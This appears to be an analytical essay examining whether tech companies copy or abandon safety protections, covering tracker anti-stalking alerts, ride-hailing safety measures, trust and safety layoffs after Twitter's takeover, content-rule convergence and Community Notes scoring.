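People attach Bluetooth trackers, which are small tags, to their keys or bags. When a lost tag comes near a phone in the same network, the phone reports the tag's location to its owner. A stalker can hide a tag in someone else's car or coat. Tile had sold trackers for years before Apple released the AirTag in April 2021, but Apple was the first of the two to include protections against stalking. According to 9to5Mac, an iPhone warned its user if an unknown AirTag was travelling with them, and an AirTag made a sound after a long separation from its owner.

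Stalkers used AirTags despite their protections, and Apple strengthened those protections after an outcry. Tile then announced Scan and Secure in October 2021 and released it in March 2022, according to The Mac Observer's *AirTag Competitor Tile Launches Scan and Secure Feature*. AppleInsider's *Nine years after launch, Tile adds anti-stalking features that AirTag had* noted that Tile's feature still lacked AirTag's automatic alert and sound.

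Tile's app can scan for a Tile that is following someone, but only if that person already suspects it, installs the app and starts the scan. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (Kumar, Raymaker and Specter, 2025) describes how the scan works, based on an examination of the Android app. The user keeps moving for about ten minutes while the app searches six times for nearby trackers. The app sends the identifiers of unknown trackers to Tile's server, which returns a list, and the user looks for one that keeps appearing.

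In February 2023, Tile weakened even this protection with Anti-Theft Mode, which let owners hide their trackers from Scan and Secure. To use it, owners had to prove their identity with an official document and a biometric scan, and agree to pay $1 million if a court convicted them of stalking someone with a Tile tracker. Life360's *Tile Takes Aim at Bluetooth Tracker Industry's Theft and Stalking Measures* (2023), a press release from Tile's parent company, said that alerts lead thieves to find the tracker and throw it away.

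That is a real disadvantage of the alerts for the person who bought the tracker. The press release also named AirTags, presented their alerts as a weakness, and promoted Tile's lack of them. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a company using the absence of a protection as a selling point.

Schneier objected in *Fines as a Security System* that the penalty won't deter attackers who have no money. Kumar and colleagues found another flaw. Tile's server removes hidden trackers from the results, but the app still detects them, so someone with a modified app can see them. A technically skilled thief could therefore find a hidden Tile that an ordinary stalking victim couldn't.

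Google, by contrast, worked with Apple on a draft standard for detecting unwanted trackers, which they published in May 2023. Tile said it supported the standard. Google then postponed its own tracker network because iPhones could not yet detect the new tags. It launched the network in April 2024, and alerts for both iPhone and Android users followed on 13 May. Google's *Find unknown trackers* lists AirTags and tags from Google's network as compatible with the alerts, but not Tiles.

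Tile may have found automatic alerts harder to provide than Apple and Google did, because they control the software on the phone and Tile has only an app. Kumar and colleagues think the app can't scan continuously in the background unless Tile joins one of its rivals' systems. Tile seemed less sure of this. *Tile Scan and Secure* (de la Broise, 2023), a presentation to an internet standards body in July 2023, listed background scans as under consideration and gave false alarms as the drawback.

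The companies also differ in whom they sell to. A stalking victim may never have heard of Tile, but probably owns a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software and so is a customer of one of those companies. The victim is usually an outsider to Tile, like the targets of toxic posts, so Tile has less reason to pay for the protection.

### Ride-hailing apps

Uber and Lyft had been competing for years before either had an emergency button in its American app. Uber introduced one in India first, in February 2015, two months after a driver raped a passenger in Delhi and the city banned the service. Uber gave American passengers a button for calling 911 in May 2018, a few weeks after CNN counted 103 Uber drivers accused by passengers of sexual assault or abuse. Lyft added its own in 2019, the same year a group of women sued it over assaults by drivers.

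Lyft may have copied Uber's emergency button, since its own was similar and came out about a year later, which was enough time to copy it. But both companies faced the same accusations, and Uber took three years to bring its button from India to the United States, which suggests that pressure mattered more than having the idea. The button was also cheap and didn't slow down journeys.

Many American cities required taxi drivers to be fingerprinted, but Uber and Lyft preferred to search records by name. They argued that fingerprint records were incomplete and could exclude people whom no court had convicted. When voters in Austin, Texas, kept a fingerprint rule in May 2016, both companies stopped operating in the city. They returned a year later, after a state law replaced the rule. Both companies complied with a fingerprint rule in New York, a much larger market. Fingerprinting slows recruitment,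 and a company that did it alone would probably have lost drivers to its rival.

A driver whom Uber banned for assaulting a passenger could still apply to Lyft, and neither company could prevent this alone. In March 2021 they began sharing the names of drivers they had banned for the most serious sexual assaults or for killing someone in an assault, through the background-check company HireRight. In December 2019, when Uber disclosed 5,981 reports of sexual assault over two years, it had promised to find a way to do this. Like the shared fingerprint databases for abusive images, this was cooperation rather than imitation.

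### Which traits predict the outcome

These cases contain 11 decisions about a protection. In the table, "visible" means an ordinary user can tell whether a product has the protection. "High friction" means the protection gets in the way of something users or drivers want to do, and "high cost" means it needs extra staff or a check on every driver. The last column records whether there had been a recent scandal about the harm in question.

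| Protection | Original and copier | Outcome | Visible | High friction | High cost | Recent scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot alert in Stories | Snapchat, Instagram | Dropped after a test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Screenshot alert in private messages | Snapchat, Instagram | Carried | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Screenshot protection in Instants | Snapchat, Instagram | Carried, in a stronger form | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
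| Location sharing off by default | Snapchat, Instagram | Carried | Yes | No | No | No |
| Report and block tools in audio rooms | Clubhouse, Twitter | Carried | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Staff answering reports from audio rooms | Clubhouse, Twitter | Nominal, though Twitter disputes this | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic alert about an unknown tracker | Apple, Tile | Dropped in favour of a manual scan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
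| Automatic alert about an unknown tracker | Apple, Google | Carried | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emergency button | Uber, Lyft | Added later | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fingerprint checks on drivers | Taxis, Uber and Lyft | Dropped where the law allowed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared records of banned drivers | Uber and Lyft together | Added later | No | No | No | Yes |

Companies adopted seven of the 11 protections in the table, counting those marked "carried" or "added later." The table excludes Tile's Anti-Theft Mode because Tile was weakening its own protection rather than deciding whether to copy one.

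| Trait | Adopted when the trait was present | Adopted when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| High friction | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| High cost | 0 of 2 | 7 of 9 |
| Recent scandal | 5 of 8 | 2 of 3 |

High cost is the best predictor of whether companies adopt a protection, since they adopted neither of the expensive ones. Visibility is the next best, followed by friction. Scandals seem to make little difference to whether a company adopts a protection, but they may affect when it does. Both protections that companies added later came after a scandal, as did Tile's manual scan.

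The result for cost depends on only two decisions. If cost made no difference, there would still be about an 11% chance (4/11 × 3/10) that both expensive protections would be among the four failures. Testing four traits also makes it more likely that at least one will seem to matter by luck. If Twitter's audio team worked better than its users thought, one of the two expensive protections would count as a success, rather than neither.

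Two pairs of decisions are more informative than the totals. Instagram dropped the screenshot alert in Stories but kept it in private messages, and Tile rejected the automatic alert that Google adopted. Within each pair, the protection was almost the same and was coded the same on all four traits, so its traits alone can't explain why the outcomes differed. How the protection would affect each product may matter more, including whether the people it protected were the company's own customers.

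The sample is also skewed towards cases that made the news, and Instagram accounts for four of the 11 decisions. Someone who already knows how a case ended can easily convince themselves that its traits fit the outcome. A better test would list every product that a few large companies copied over several years, then have one group of researchers record the outcomes and another code the traits without knowing them. Until someone does that, the table is only a guide to which explanations to look for in other cases.

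## Whether cuts to safety teams spread

Protections that needed extra staff or checks fared worst when companies copied one another's products. Twitter offers a larger test of whether companies also copy cuts to safety staff. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and fired thousands of people, including many who worked on safety. Within five months, Google, Twitch and Microsoft had also cut safety or ethics teams, and Meta had announced 21,000 job losses. The whole technology industry was shedding jobs that winter, so these companies may have been responding to the same pressures rather than following Musk.

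### Who cut what, and when

| Date | Company | Jobs cut in total | Known cuts to safety or ethics staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2022 | Twitter | Up to 3,700, almost half the company | Many people who dealt with hate speech and harassment |
| 9 November 2022 | Meta | 11,000 | Not disclosed |
| 6 January 2023 | Twitter | At least a dozen | Policy and moderation staff in Dublin and Singapore |
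| January 2023 | Meta's main moderation contractor in Africa | 200 | Content moderators |
| Early 2023 | Alphabet, Google's parent | 12,000 | At least a third of Jigsaw |
| March 2023 | Twitch | Part of a wider round | Some trust and safety and responsible AI staff |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | 10,000, including earlier cuts | The Ethics and Society team |
| March 2023 | Meta | 10,000 more | Not disclosed |

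*Elon Musk could learn from Mark Zuckerberg when it comes to layoffs* (Berger, 2022) covered the first two rounds of layoffs as they happened. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported that the January round at Twitter was small but included senior people, such as the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. Ella Irwin, Twitter's head of trust and safety, replied that the company had merged some teams, removed roles with too little work, and added staff to handle appeals.

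The totals for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Fortune (2023). The losses at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, come from Competition Policy International's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023). Microsoft's team had helped product developers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft told CNN that it still had hundreds of people on such work, some of them in new teams (Duffy, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, 2023). Meta's contractor in Africa said it was cutting 200 employees as it moved out of content review, according to Competition Policy International. So of the cuts in the table, those at Twitter, Twitch and this contractor clearly affected people who dealt with abuse on a platform.

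People often quote total layoffs at technology companies as if they were all cuts to safety teams. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* says that more than 40,000 layoffs at Meta, X and Google severely diminished their safety teams, but that figure covers every kind of job. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2023) told X that technology companies had laid off over 100,000 staff who "in part" helped to keep people safe online. A professional association puts the number of trust and safety workers worldwide at just over 100,000, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), so if everyone laid off had worked in safety, hardly anyone would have been left in the field.

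### What the companies told governments

At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Senator Thom Tillis asked five chief executives how many people worked on safety. The Media Leader's *‘Blood on your hands’* reports that Meta and TikTok each said 40,000, X said 2,300, Snap said 2,000 and Discord said "hundreds of people". It was unclear how many of them worked for contractors.

X, as Musk had renamed Twitter, had about 245 million daily users in 2023, or one safety worker for every 107,000. Meta had 3.19 billion, or one for every 80,000. X therefore had fewer safety workers per user, but the difference was much smaller than the difference in total safety staff, assuming the two companies counted the same kinds of workers.

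Cuts to safety teams may not have spread, since even Twitter's own figures conflict on whether its team shrank. In September 2022, just before the takeover, a Twitter executive told the Senate that 2,200 people worked on trust and safety, according to TechCrunch's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter dodge questions on social media* (2022). The company's 2024 figure was 100 higher, which would mean the safety staff grew under Musk. Yet X told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut them by a third. The 2024 figure explicitly included content moderation, while the 2022 figure may have left out some moderators or contractors.

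The Australian data are more useful because the regulator asked about several kinds of staff separately. The safety and policy figures below come from the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. The figure for all employees comes from *Mark Zuckerberg credits Elon Musk with kicking off the tech trend* (Mollman, 2023), which cites a fall from about 7,500 people to fewer than 2,000 by February 2023.

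| Staff at Twitter/X | Reduction after the takeover |
|---|---|
| All employees | At least 73% |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
| Public policy staff | Almost 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | More than half |
| All trust and safety staff | A third |

Musk therefore doesn't seem to have singled out safety. The team of engineers who built Twitter's safety tools shrank by about the same proportion as the rest of the staff, and the safety staff as a whole shrank by less. Contractors probably account for much of the difference between the last two rows. A platform can keep its safety headcount fairly steady by retaining outside reviewers while losing the people who write the rules and maintain the software.

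Meta's figures are hard to interpret. In written answers to the Senate, Meta (2024) said that it had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security in 2022 and still had around 40,000 after the layoffs. It gave the same number in 2025, according to *Content Moderation Futures*. But its spending on safety and security rose from about $5 billion in 2021 to $6 billion in 2022, then fell back to $5 billion in 2023. Because these figures are so rounded, the fall could be anything from trivial to quite large. Meta said the restructuring did not change its commitment to child safety, but it didn't say how many of the 40,000 were reviewers and how many were specialists.

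Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, gave senators much more detail, and the figures in its *Questions for the Record* (2024) mostly went up.

| Year | Full-time safety staff | Cost of safety staff | Spending on safety tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| 2020 | 37 | $4.9 million | $3.4 million |
| 2021 | 81 | $9.4 million | $24.3 million |
| 2022 | 79 | $18.4 million | $36.3 million |
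| 2023 | 90 | $29.6 million | $60 million |

Discord also increased its outside agents from 10 in 2019 to about 250 in 2023. It was growing fast from a low base, and it still didn't monitor livestreams for child abuse, which it said would take resources from other safety work. But its safety team grew in the year when companies were supposedly copying Musk.

### Whether the others were following Musk

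It is often claimed that cuts to safety teams spread from Twitter to other companies. An article in the *Columbia Journalism Review* says that Musk "paved the way" and that Meta, Amazon and Alphabet followed. Katie Paul, who runs a group that investigates technology companies, told CNN that Twitter's first move "provided cover for them".

The best evidence is an unusually candid podcast interview that Mark Zuckerberg gave in June 2023. He said that Musk's actions had led him and others in the industry to ask whether they were making enough similar changes. He thought many executives had already agreed with such changes but had been "a little shy about doing them".

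But Zuckerberg was praising Musk for removing layers of management and putting engineers closer to the top, and he didn't mention safety teams. The closest he came was saying that companies build up large support functions over time and need them "in the right proportion", with marketing and legal advice as his examples. A trust and safety team could easily count as a support function too, especially at a company that wants a higher share of engineers, but that is an inference.

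The dates also limit what Musk could have influenced. Meta announced its first 11,000 job cuts five days after Twitter's, and a company can't plan a layoff of that size in five days. If Meta copied Twitter, it probably did so in its second round, four months later. Zuckerberg also removed layers of management in that round, and he said that financial need didn't fully explain it.

Financial pressure explains the timing of the first cuts better than copying does. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, when demand was high and interest rates were low. By early 2023 they faced falling profits and share prices (Fortune, 2023). UW News (2025) reports more than 500,000 layoffs of technology workers from 2022 to 2024. Salesforce also cut jobs, though it sells business software and had little reason to copy a social network.

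Musk's financial problem was more severe. Twitter had an operating loss of $493 million in 2021, according to X Corp.'s *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024). He then financed part of the purchase with almost $13 billion of debt, with interest of around $1.5 billion a year, or about 30% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. He said the company would have gone bankrupt without immediate cuts, but later admitted that he probably shouldn't have fired some of the people he did.

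Financial pressure explains why companies cut jobs, but not which ones they chose. Jigsaw lost at least a third of its staff, a far larger share than Alphabet as a whole. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, gave CNN an explanation that doesn't depend on companies copying each other. She said companies had spent years building up safety teams and "all they keep getting is criticized", so chief executives may have begun to wonder whether the investment was worthwhile. American legislators had also passed few new rules requiring it. The race to the top could fail in this way, with companies paying for protections but getting no credit for them.

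Paul's idea of cover is compatible with all this, and the payoff table from the voice-chat example shows how it could work. Suppose public criticism costs a company $3 million a year if it is the first to drop its check on new speakers. Dropping the check gains at most $2 million, so neither company does it. Then Harbor gets a new owner who doesn't mind criticism and drops its check anyway. Lantern would now gain $1 million by doing the same, before counting any criticism. If journalists have become so used to dropped checks by then that criticism would cost Lantern only half a million, Lantern will follow. Its managers have learned nothing from Harbor about whether the check works. They already wanted to save the money, and criticism would now cost them less than they would gain.

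Investors may have encouraged imitation too. Meta's shares had risen by about 112% in 2023 by the time Zuckerberg gave his interview. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, argues that other executives learned a similar lesson from X. Users and advertisers left after the cuts and revenue fell, but by 2025 some advertisers seemed to be returning, and rivals such as Threads and Bluesky had not displaced X. Jackson is arguing for tougher government action, and X's recovery had other possible causes, including Musk's political influence. Still, X's survival would have given rivals less reason to fear the consequences of a smaller safety team.

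Twitter's example probably made later cuts easier and may have shaped Meta's second round. But there is little sign that it caused the wave of layoffs, and the disclosed figures don't show that Meta or Discord copied Twitter's cuts to safety staff.

### What safety workers think happened

People inside these teams might know more about motives than outsiders do. For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed 20 trust and safety professionals about their work in the context of the 2022–23 layoffs. The interviewees came from gaming, marketplaces and AI platforms, according to *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026). Moran and colleagues found that disturbing material, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding of the work all harmed workers' well-being.

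Some interviewees thought companies were experimenting. One suspected that, around elections, several were trying to "test the boundaries of how little moderation they can do". If that is right, companies could learn from each other's experiments, and a cut that caused no scandal at one would encourage others to make cuts too. Another interviewee said that a chief executive's job was to maximise shareholder value and that safety would get support only when it helped do that. Others believed safety did help, because advertisers such as Coca-Cola won't put their ads beside racist posts.

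These are informed opinions from a small group, and a safety worker who has just watched colleagues lose their jobs may judge the company harshly. The interviews can't establish what the executives were thinking or how many people left the field. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 professionals between June 2023 and July 2024, and all but two still worked in safety or closely related jobs. But the researchers recruited people at industry events and through other interviewees, which would tend to miss anyone who had left.

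Since then, political pressure in the United States has turned against safety teams. Jackson describes years of lawsuits, congressional inquiries and threats from Republicans who accused platforms of censoring conservatives. He thinks this contributed to the cuts. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration has barred visas for skilled foreign workers involved in what the administration calls censorship. Employing fewer such people now helps a company avoid political risk as well as cost. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes continuing layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft, which also loosened some of their content rules in these years.

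### Whether software replaced the missing people

The companies' main reply is that they protect users as well as before with fewer people. In January 2023, Irwin said Twitter had thousands of people working on content moderation and had not cut the teams that did it daily (Ali, 2023, *Twitter Keeps The Layoff Trend Going For Its Trust And Safety Team*). X later admitted that it had more than halved the number of moderators it employed directly. This is hard to reconcile with Irwin's statement, unless most of the cuts came afterwards or Irwin was thinking mainly of contractors.

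X made a more detailed case for automation in its answers to the Senate. It said it had suspended 12.4 million accounts for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million in 2022. In February 2023 it began sending fully automated reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Before then, an employee had reviewed and written every report. Software now matched uploads against fingerprints of known images, suspended the account and filed the report within minutes.

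However, by X's own figures, people did most of the reporting. The automated system filed just over 50,000 reports in about a year. Over the same period, X gave its moderators more training, and their manual reports rose from an average of 6,300 a month to 64,000 a month between June and November 2023. That is about 384,000 manual reports in six months, more than seven times the automated system's total.

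Automation also worked poorly on anything less clear-cut than a known image. X built a model to detect posts discussing child exploitation, then restricted it to some languages and users because it flagged innocent posts. X told senators that it wanted to hire 100 safety agents in Austin, Texas, and rely less on contractors, because in-house staff would specialise more and leave less often. Those reasons would equally have justified keeping the people it had fired.

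A former Twitch safety employee told CNN that the company had been sending more abuse reports to outside contractors, and that this had made managers comfortable with cutting its own team. The employee thought contractors and automated tools could react to reports but were much less useful for deciding what the rules should be. Livestreaming makes this problem worse because broadcasts can't be checked before people see them.

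Meta has gone further by automating some of that judgement. Jackson reports that the company replaced human-led impact assessments, in which staff consider the harm a change might do, with assessments by large language models. This matters more for copied products than automatically removing posts does. Twitter's employees at least raised the problem of policing live audio in Spaces, though managers overruled them. An AI system could also flag such problems, perhaps more consistently, if the company sets it up to do so and heeds its warnings.

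### What changed for users

The eSafety Commissioner linked X's staff cuts to slower responses, which is the most direct evidence that the cuts reduced protection. The link is plausible because fewer reviewers usually means a longer queue, but response times don't measure how much more abuse people saw.

Most of the other figures can't show that either. X's rise in suspensions could mean that it was catching a larger share of offenders, that there were more offenders, or both. Suspensions can rise even while the share of offenders caught falls. X also said it had reduced successful searches for known child abuse material by over 99% since December 2022, but people who trade such material change their search terms. Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that Stanford researchers had recently found X failing to block dozens of known abuse images. Software should be best at matching known images, so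 the failure might reflect the loss of safety engineers, but it could also have been an unrelated fault.

A proper test would use the same method to measure what users saw before and after the cuts, at companies that made them and at companies that didn't. Even then, the effect of staffing would be hard to isolate at Twitter, because Musk altered the rules and let banned users back while he was firing people. The Shorenstein Center cites a University of Southern California survey in which a third of Twitter and Facebook users said they came across harmful content, but a single survey can't show whether the share had risen. House Democrats complained to X about a surge of graphic and hateful posts in late 2023, when a war had just begun in Gaza and every platform was carrying more such posts.

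A large safety staff doesn't guarantee protection. Researchers from New York University and the campaign group Global Witness tested whether TikTok would catch advertisements containing false or misleading election information. TikTok failed to catch about 90% of them, although it bans political advertising and says it has 40,000 people working on safety.

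## Whether content rules converge

Platforms publish their content rules, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies, so anyone can see how the rules have changed. Most large platforms banned more kinds of speech in the years after 2014. From late 2022, several loosened their rules. Several rivals made each change within a few years, perhaps because they copied one another or because they all faced the same pressure.

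### Hate speech rules at eight platforms

Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou (2023), in *Scope Creep*, traced the hate speech rules of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube from each platform's founding to March 2023, using terms of service and community guidelines collected mostly from the Internet Archive. They counted a passage as a hate speech rule if it used the word "hate" or "hatred" about speech, or if it banned content such as threats and slurs aimed at people because of their identity. They then recorded what each platform banned and which groups it named.

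| Banned under hate speech rules | Platforms in 2014 | Platforms in 2018 | Platforms in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in general | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Threats or incitement to violence | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Support for organised hate | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dehumanising language | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conspiracy theories about a group | 0 | 0 | 2 |

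The lists of protected groups grew too. The average policy named fewer than five characteristics before 2011, eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. YouTube's first rules covered only race and ethnicity. By the end of 2019 it protected 14 characteristics, including caste, immigration status and being a victim of a major event.

The rules clearly became stricter, but whether they became more alike depends on the measure, because rivals ended up with many more rules in common and also many more differences. The study tracked 15 kinds of banned speech, including the seven in the table, on eight platforms. Any two platforms differed on an average of 2.5 of the 15 in 2014 and 6.8 in 2023. But in 2014 most platforms agreed only because they had no rule. Among the kinds of speech that at least one platform in a pair banned, the share that both banned rose from about 9% to 41% over the same period.

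There is some evidence that platforms copy each other's content rules. Twitter and Reddit were late to ban hate speech, and their first bans protected far more groups than the first bans at platforms that had acted earlier. Mchangama and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have used their rivals' rules as a blueprint. Both had defended nearly unrestricted speech for over a decade, which makes it hard to believe the alternative explanation, that they had always had an unusually broad idea of hate speech.

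Outside pressure could have produced the same long lists. Once a platform protects one group, it can't easily refuse the next without seeming biased, which the legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls "censorship envy". Germany also passed a law in 2017 requiring platforms to remove illegal hate speech quickly. But platforms broadened their rules at different times, both before and after 2018, so the law can't explain the whole trend. The study's dates can be off by up to a year, so they are too imprecise to show which platform followed which.

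Mchangama and colleagues work for a free speech project and think the rules now go well beyond what international human rights law supports. Their perspective affects this verdict more than it affects their counts, which come from published documents. They also warn against assuming that broader rules mean more removals. YouTube removed 18,950 videos for hate speech in the last quarter of 2018 and 88,589 a year later, after broadening its rules. But hate speech's share of its removals then halved in the spring of 2020, although YouTube had not narrowed its rules.

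### Why similar rules differ in detail

Two platforms can ban the same thing and still protect their users quite differently. One might define harassment, explain how to report it and offer an appeal, while the other just asks people in a single sentence to be kind.

In *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (2024), Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues examined the content rules of the 43 largest English-language platforms that host users' posts, including Facebook, Etsy and Pornhub. In mid-2023 they used software to collect more than 8,500 web pages, then marked up by hand the passages on copyright, harmful speech and misleading content.

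All 43 platforms addressed each topic, but only 21 defined anything they banned, and only 17 had every component the researchers considered necessary, such as reasons for the rules, methods of finding violations, and a way to appeal. The type of platform didn't predict completeness. Facebook and YouTube had all the components, and so did one of the five pornography sites, but none of the four news sites did.

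Copyright is a useful comparison because it is the only one of the three topics governed by detailed American law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform avoids liability for users' infringements if it removes material when the owner complains, lets the user object, and bans repeat offenders. Platforms have written their copyright rules to match. Of the passages about appeals, 75% concerned copyright and only 9% harmful speech. When platforms explained their rules, they cited community values or safety 83% of the time for harmful speech and 21% of the time for copyright.

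The same companies therefore had clearer and more consistent procedures where a law required them than where it didn't. This supports the view that outside pressure determines rules, at least their structure. But copyright owners are also usually richer and quicker to sue than people harassed online, so the law's wording may not fully explain the difference.

Public opinion can have a similar effect. Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms’ Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) compared the rules of 13 platforms and found that they agreed most on issues where society agrees. Nearly all banned spam, and most had explicit rules against terrorism. They differed much more on false information and hate speech. Twitter's rules ran to 23,110 words, Facebook's to 12,960, and those of the messaging app Signal to 180. Signal's rules are shorter partly because it can't read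 its users' encrypted messages.

Two platforms that both ban terrorist propaganda have probably not copied each other, because almost anyone writing rules for a platform would ban it. Whether a platform moderates content at all seems to depend partly on how it is funded. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) examined 67 platforms and found only two that did no moderation, both funded by subscriptions rather than advertising. Two cases are very few, but they fit the idea that advertisers make platforms remove content.

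### Banning Alex Jones and Donald Trump

Bans on famous users are easier to date than rule changes. Alex Jones, an American broadcaster, had claimed for years that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was a hoax. Several companies removed him within a day of one another in August 2018. In January 2021 they acted against President Trump after his supporters attacked the US Capitol.

| Company | Alex Jones, 2018 | Donald Trump, 2021 |
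|---|---|---|
| Apple | 5 August: removes most of his podcasts | Not applicable |
| Facebook | 6 August: removes four of his pages | 6 January: blocks him for 24 hours; 7 January: extends this indefinitely |
| YouTube | 6 August: closes his channel | 12 January: stops new uploads for at least a week, later extended |
| Spotify | 6 August: removes his podcast | Not applicable |
| Twitter | 6 September: bans him permanently | 6 January: locks his account for 12 hours; 8 January: bans him permanently |
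| Snapchat | Not applicable | 6 January: locks his account; 13 January: announces a permanent ban |

A rival can copy a ban the same night because, unlike a complicated feature, it takes only a decision. Apple's decision is the obvious trigger for the action Facebook, YouTube and Spotify all took against Jones on 6 August, since nothing he did the day before explains the timing. Facebook and YouTube had already penalised him in late July, and parents of a murdered child had publicly appealed to Mark Zuckerberg. The companies had probably had the same reasons to act for weeks, and Apple made acting easier, much as Twitter's layoffs may have made layoffs easier for other companies.

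Twitter resisted banning Jones for a month. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that Jones hadn't broken its rules and that the company shouldn't simply react to outside pressure. Twitter then banned Jones on its own grounds, after he posted videos of himself berating a journalist in Washington.

The Trump bans look less like copying. The companies were all responding to the same attack, like the people in Shalizi and Thomas's example who all jump off a bridge because it is collapsing. They also chose different penalties. Facebook later changed its indefinite suspension to two years, while Twitter's ban was meant to be permanent.

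The reinstatements were more spread out than the bans. Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022, soon after Musk's takeover. Meta followed in February 2023 and YouTube in March. Musk's decision may have made theirs less controversial, but Meta had already announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider Trump's suspension after two years. When Musk reinstated Alex Jones on X in December 2023, Facebook and YouTube did not follow, which suggests that they were not simply copying X.

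Near-simultaneous bans also raise Douek's worry about content cartels, since a user wrongly banned everywhere has nowhere else to go.

### How platforms loosened their rules

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Stops enforcing its ban on false claims about COVID-19 |
| April 2023 | Twitter | Deletes an explicit ban on deliberately misgendering transgender people |
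| June 2023 | YouTube | Stops removing false claims that widespread fraud occurred in the 2020 US election |
| June 2023 | Meta | Ends its special COVID-19 rules in the United States and many other countries |
| December 2024 | YouTube | Tells reviewers to leave up more rule-breaking videos if they are in the public interest |
| January 2025 | Meta | Announces the end of US fact-checking and relaxes rules on speech about immigration and gender |
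| September 2025 | YouTube | Says it will let some creators return whom it banned under abandoned COVID-19 and election rules |

*Big Tech Backslide* (2023), a report by the American campaign group Free Press, found that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped 17 policies between them from November 2022 to November 2023. This often-repeated figure is a combined total, so it doesn't show that each company dropped 17 policies or that all three dropped the same ones. It also leaves out policies the companies added. In November 2023, for example, YouTube announced that creators would have to label realistic AI-generated videos, and Meta announced a similar requirement for political advertisements. The total is reasonable evidence that Free Press found many protections weakened, but it doesn't show whether the companies were following one another.

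Other companies loosened their content rules months after Twitter loosened similar ones, which fits the view that competition leads platforms to drop protections. But each later change had another plausible cause. Meta ended its COVID-19 rules a month after the World Health Organization declared the emergency over. YouTube said that removing claims about the 2020 election could restrict political speech without much reducing the risk of violence.

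Meta's changes to its content rules in January 2025 are the best-documented case, and they involved imitation and pressure. In the announcement video, Zuckerberg said Meta would introduce community notes "similar to X" and called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. Trump, who was about to return to office, had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg. He answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats.

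Geography helps to separate the two explanations. Meta started replacing fact-checkers in the United States, where the political pressure was strongest, and kept them in other countries. If it had merely decided that X had a better system, it could have replaced them everywhere. *Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites press reports indicating that Meta had renewed fact-checking contracts for 2026 with less money. However, Meta changed its hate speech rules worldwide, so American politics affected users in countries where nobody had asked for the change.

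### How Community Notes chooses a note

Meta copied Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short notes to add context to posts and other volunteers rate the notes. Twitter, now X, began testing it as Birdwatch in January 2021, well before Musk bought the company, and introduced it worldwide in December 2022.

The system selects notes that people find helpful even when they usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. With a simple vote, the larger political side could publish whatever it liked. The system estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, without asking about their politics, and places people who tend to disagree at opposite ends of a scale.

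X has published the formula. Leaving out some refinements, it predicts a rating as

rating = μ + g + i + (v × f)

Here μ is the average rating of all notes, g is how generous the rater usually is, v is the rater's viewpoint and f is the note's slant. The remaining term, i, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. According to X's documentation, the usual threshold for publishing a note is an i of 0.40.

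Suppose 20 people of average generosity rate two notes as 1 (helpful) or 0 (unhelpful). Sixteen have a viewpoint of −1 and four of +1. The average rating of all notes is 0.3. Note A says that a photograph is from 2019. Note B says that the senator who posted it always lies.

| | Helpful votes from the 16 | Helpful votes from the 4 | All helpful votes | Slant, f | Score, i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
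| Note A | 12 | 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Note B | 16 | 0 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.20 |

Three-quarters of each group liked note A, so its slant is zero and its score is 0.75 − 0.3, or 0.45. Note B's average rating was 1 in one group and 0 in the other. The formula matches those ratings only if note B's slant, f, is −0.5 and its score, i, is 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Only note A appears, even though note B won more votes.

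The real system calculates the viewpoints and scores together from all ratings. It also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a real note with 20 ratings would score somewhat lower.

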